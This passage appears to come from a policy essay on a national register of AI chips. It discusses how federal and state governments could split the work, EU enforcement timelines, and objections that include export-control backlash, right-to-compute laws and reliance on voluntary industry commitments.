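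The United States regulates radioactive material in a way that offers a good model for dividing the work between federal and state governments. About 40 states license and inspect most users under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the tracking system for dangerous sources is national. A chip regulator could similarly keep one federal register and pay willing states to inspect the smaller sites. It could not force states to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order local police to run background checks on handgun buyers.

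Congress is considering a different division of federal and state powers for model safety. According to Kasanmascheff, a draft of the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. This approach would work badly for a chip register, though it may suit safety rules. If California required declarations starting at eight H100-equivalents and Texas at 17, a company with sites in both states would have to keep two sets of records, and nobody could add up the totals. A federal law should set a single national threshold and format, and give state officials access to the entries for their own state.

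The EU has a similar problem with its member states. National authorities can inspect on behalf of the AI Office. If they suspect a violation in a system that only the AI Office supervises, they can ask the Office to step in, and it has up to four months to say whether it will. A chip regulator with the same deadline would usually arrive long after the chips had left.

### The case against any chip regulator

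Some critics think no part of government should have this job, partly on economic grounds. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He expects the chip bills now before Congress, including the Chip Security Act, to have the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

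The satellite example deserves attention, especially because most commercial satellites didn't return to lighter rules until 2014. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They cover sales inside China, where US export controls already keep out the best American chips, so we can infer little from them about buyers who have a free choice. A register also doesn't stop anyone from buying. Foreign customers might still resent having to report to Washington, which is a good argument for letting their own governments keep the entries. That argument doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

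Another argument is that computing is a right. Montana passed the first state "right to compute" law in 2025, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has offered a version to other states. Under Montana's law, the government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

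Such a law binds the state and its local governments, but it could not block a federal register, because valid federal law overrides state law. Even in Montana, a state rule that only requires owners to report their chips might be upheld, since owners could still keep and use them. A rule that forbids transfers without approval, like the one in the MIRI draft, would be much harder for a state to defend. The main practical effect of these laws may be that some states refuse to lend their inspectors.

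The fear behind the legal argument is that a list of owners will make it easier to take their property later. Congress acted on a similar fear in 1986, when it barred the federal government from setting up a general register of firearms. Supporters of a chip register can't dismiss that fear, because some of them do want the option of shutting down large clusters. They can reply that a high threshold would exclude almost every private citizen. The law could also require a new vote in Congress before anyone used the register to restrict chips, and make the register expire after, say, seven years unless Congress renewed it. Together with the limits on surveillance, these measures would answer much of the objection, though not for people who also distrust Congress.

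A more moderate view is that companies can police themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September 2026, largely relies on self-policing. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

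This is quicker than legislation, and the auditors could one day count chips too. The Accord could also reduce how often a regulator needs to visit Google. But the six companies include only two of the five largest chip owners, leaving out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A company set up to smuggle chips would have no reason to sign a voluntary agreement. Such an agreement also gives nobody the power to enter a building or demand a document, so it offers no way to find a warehouse full of undeclared servers.
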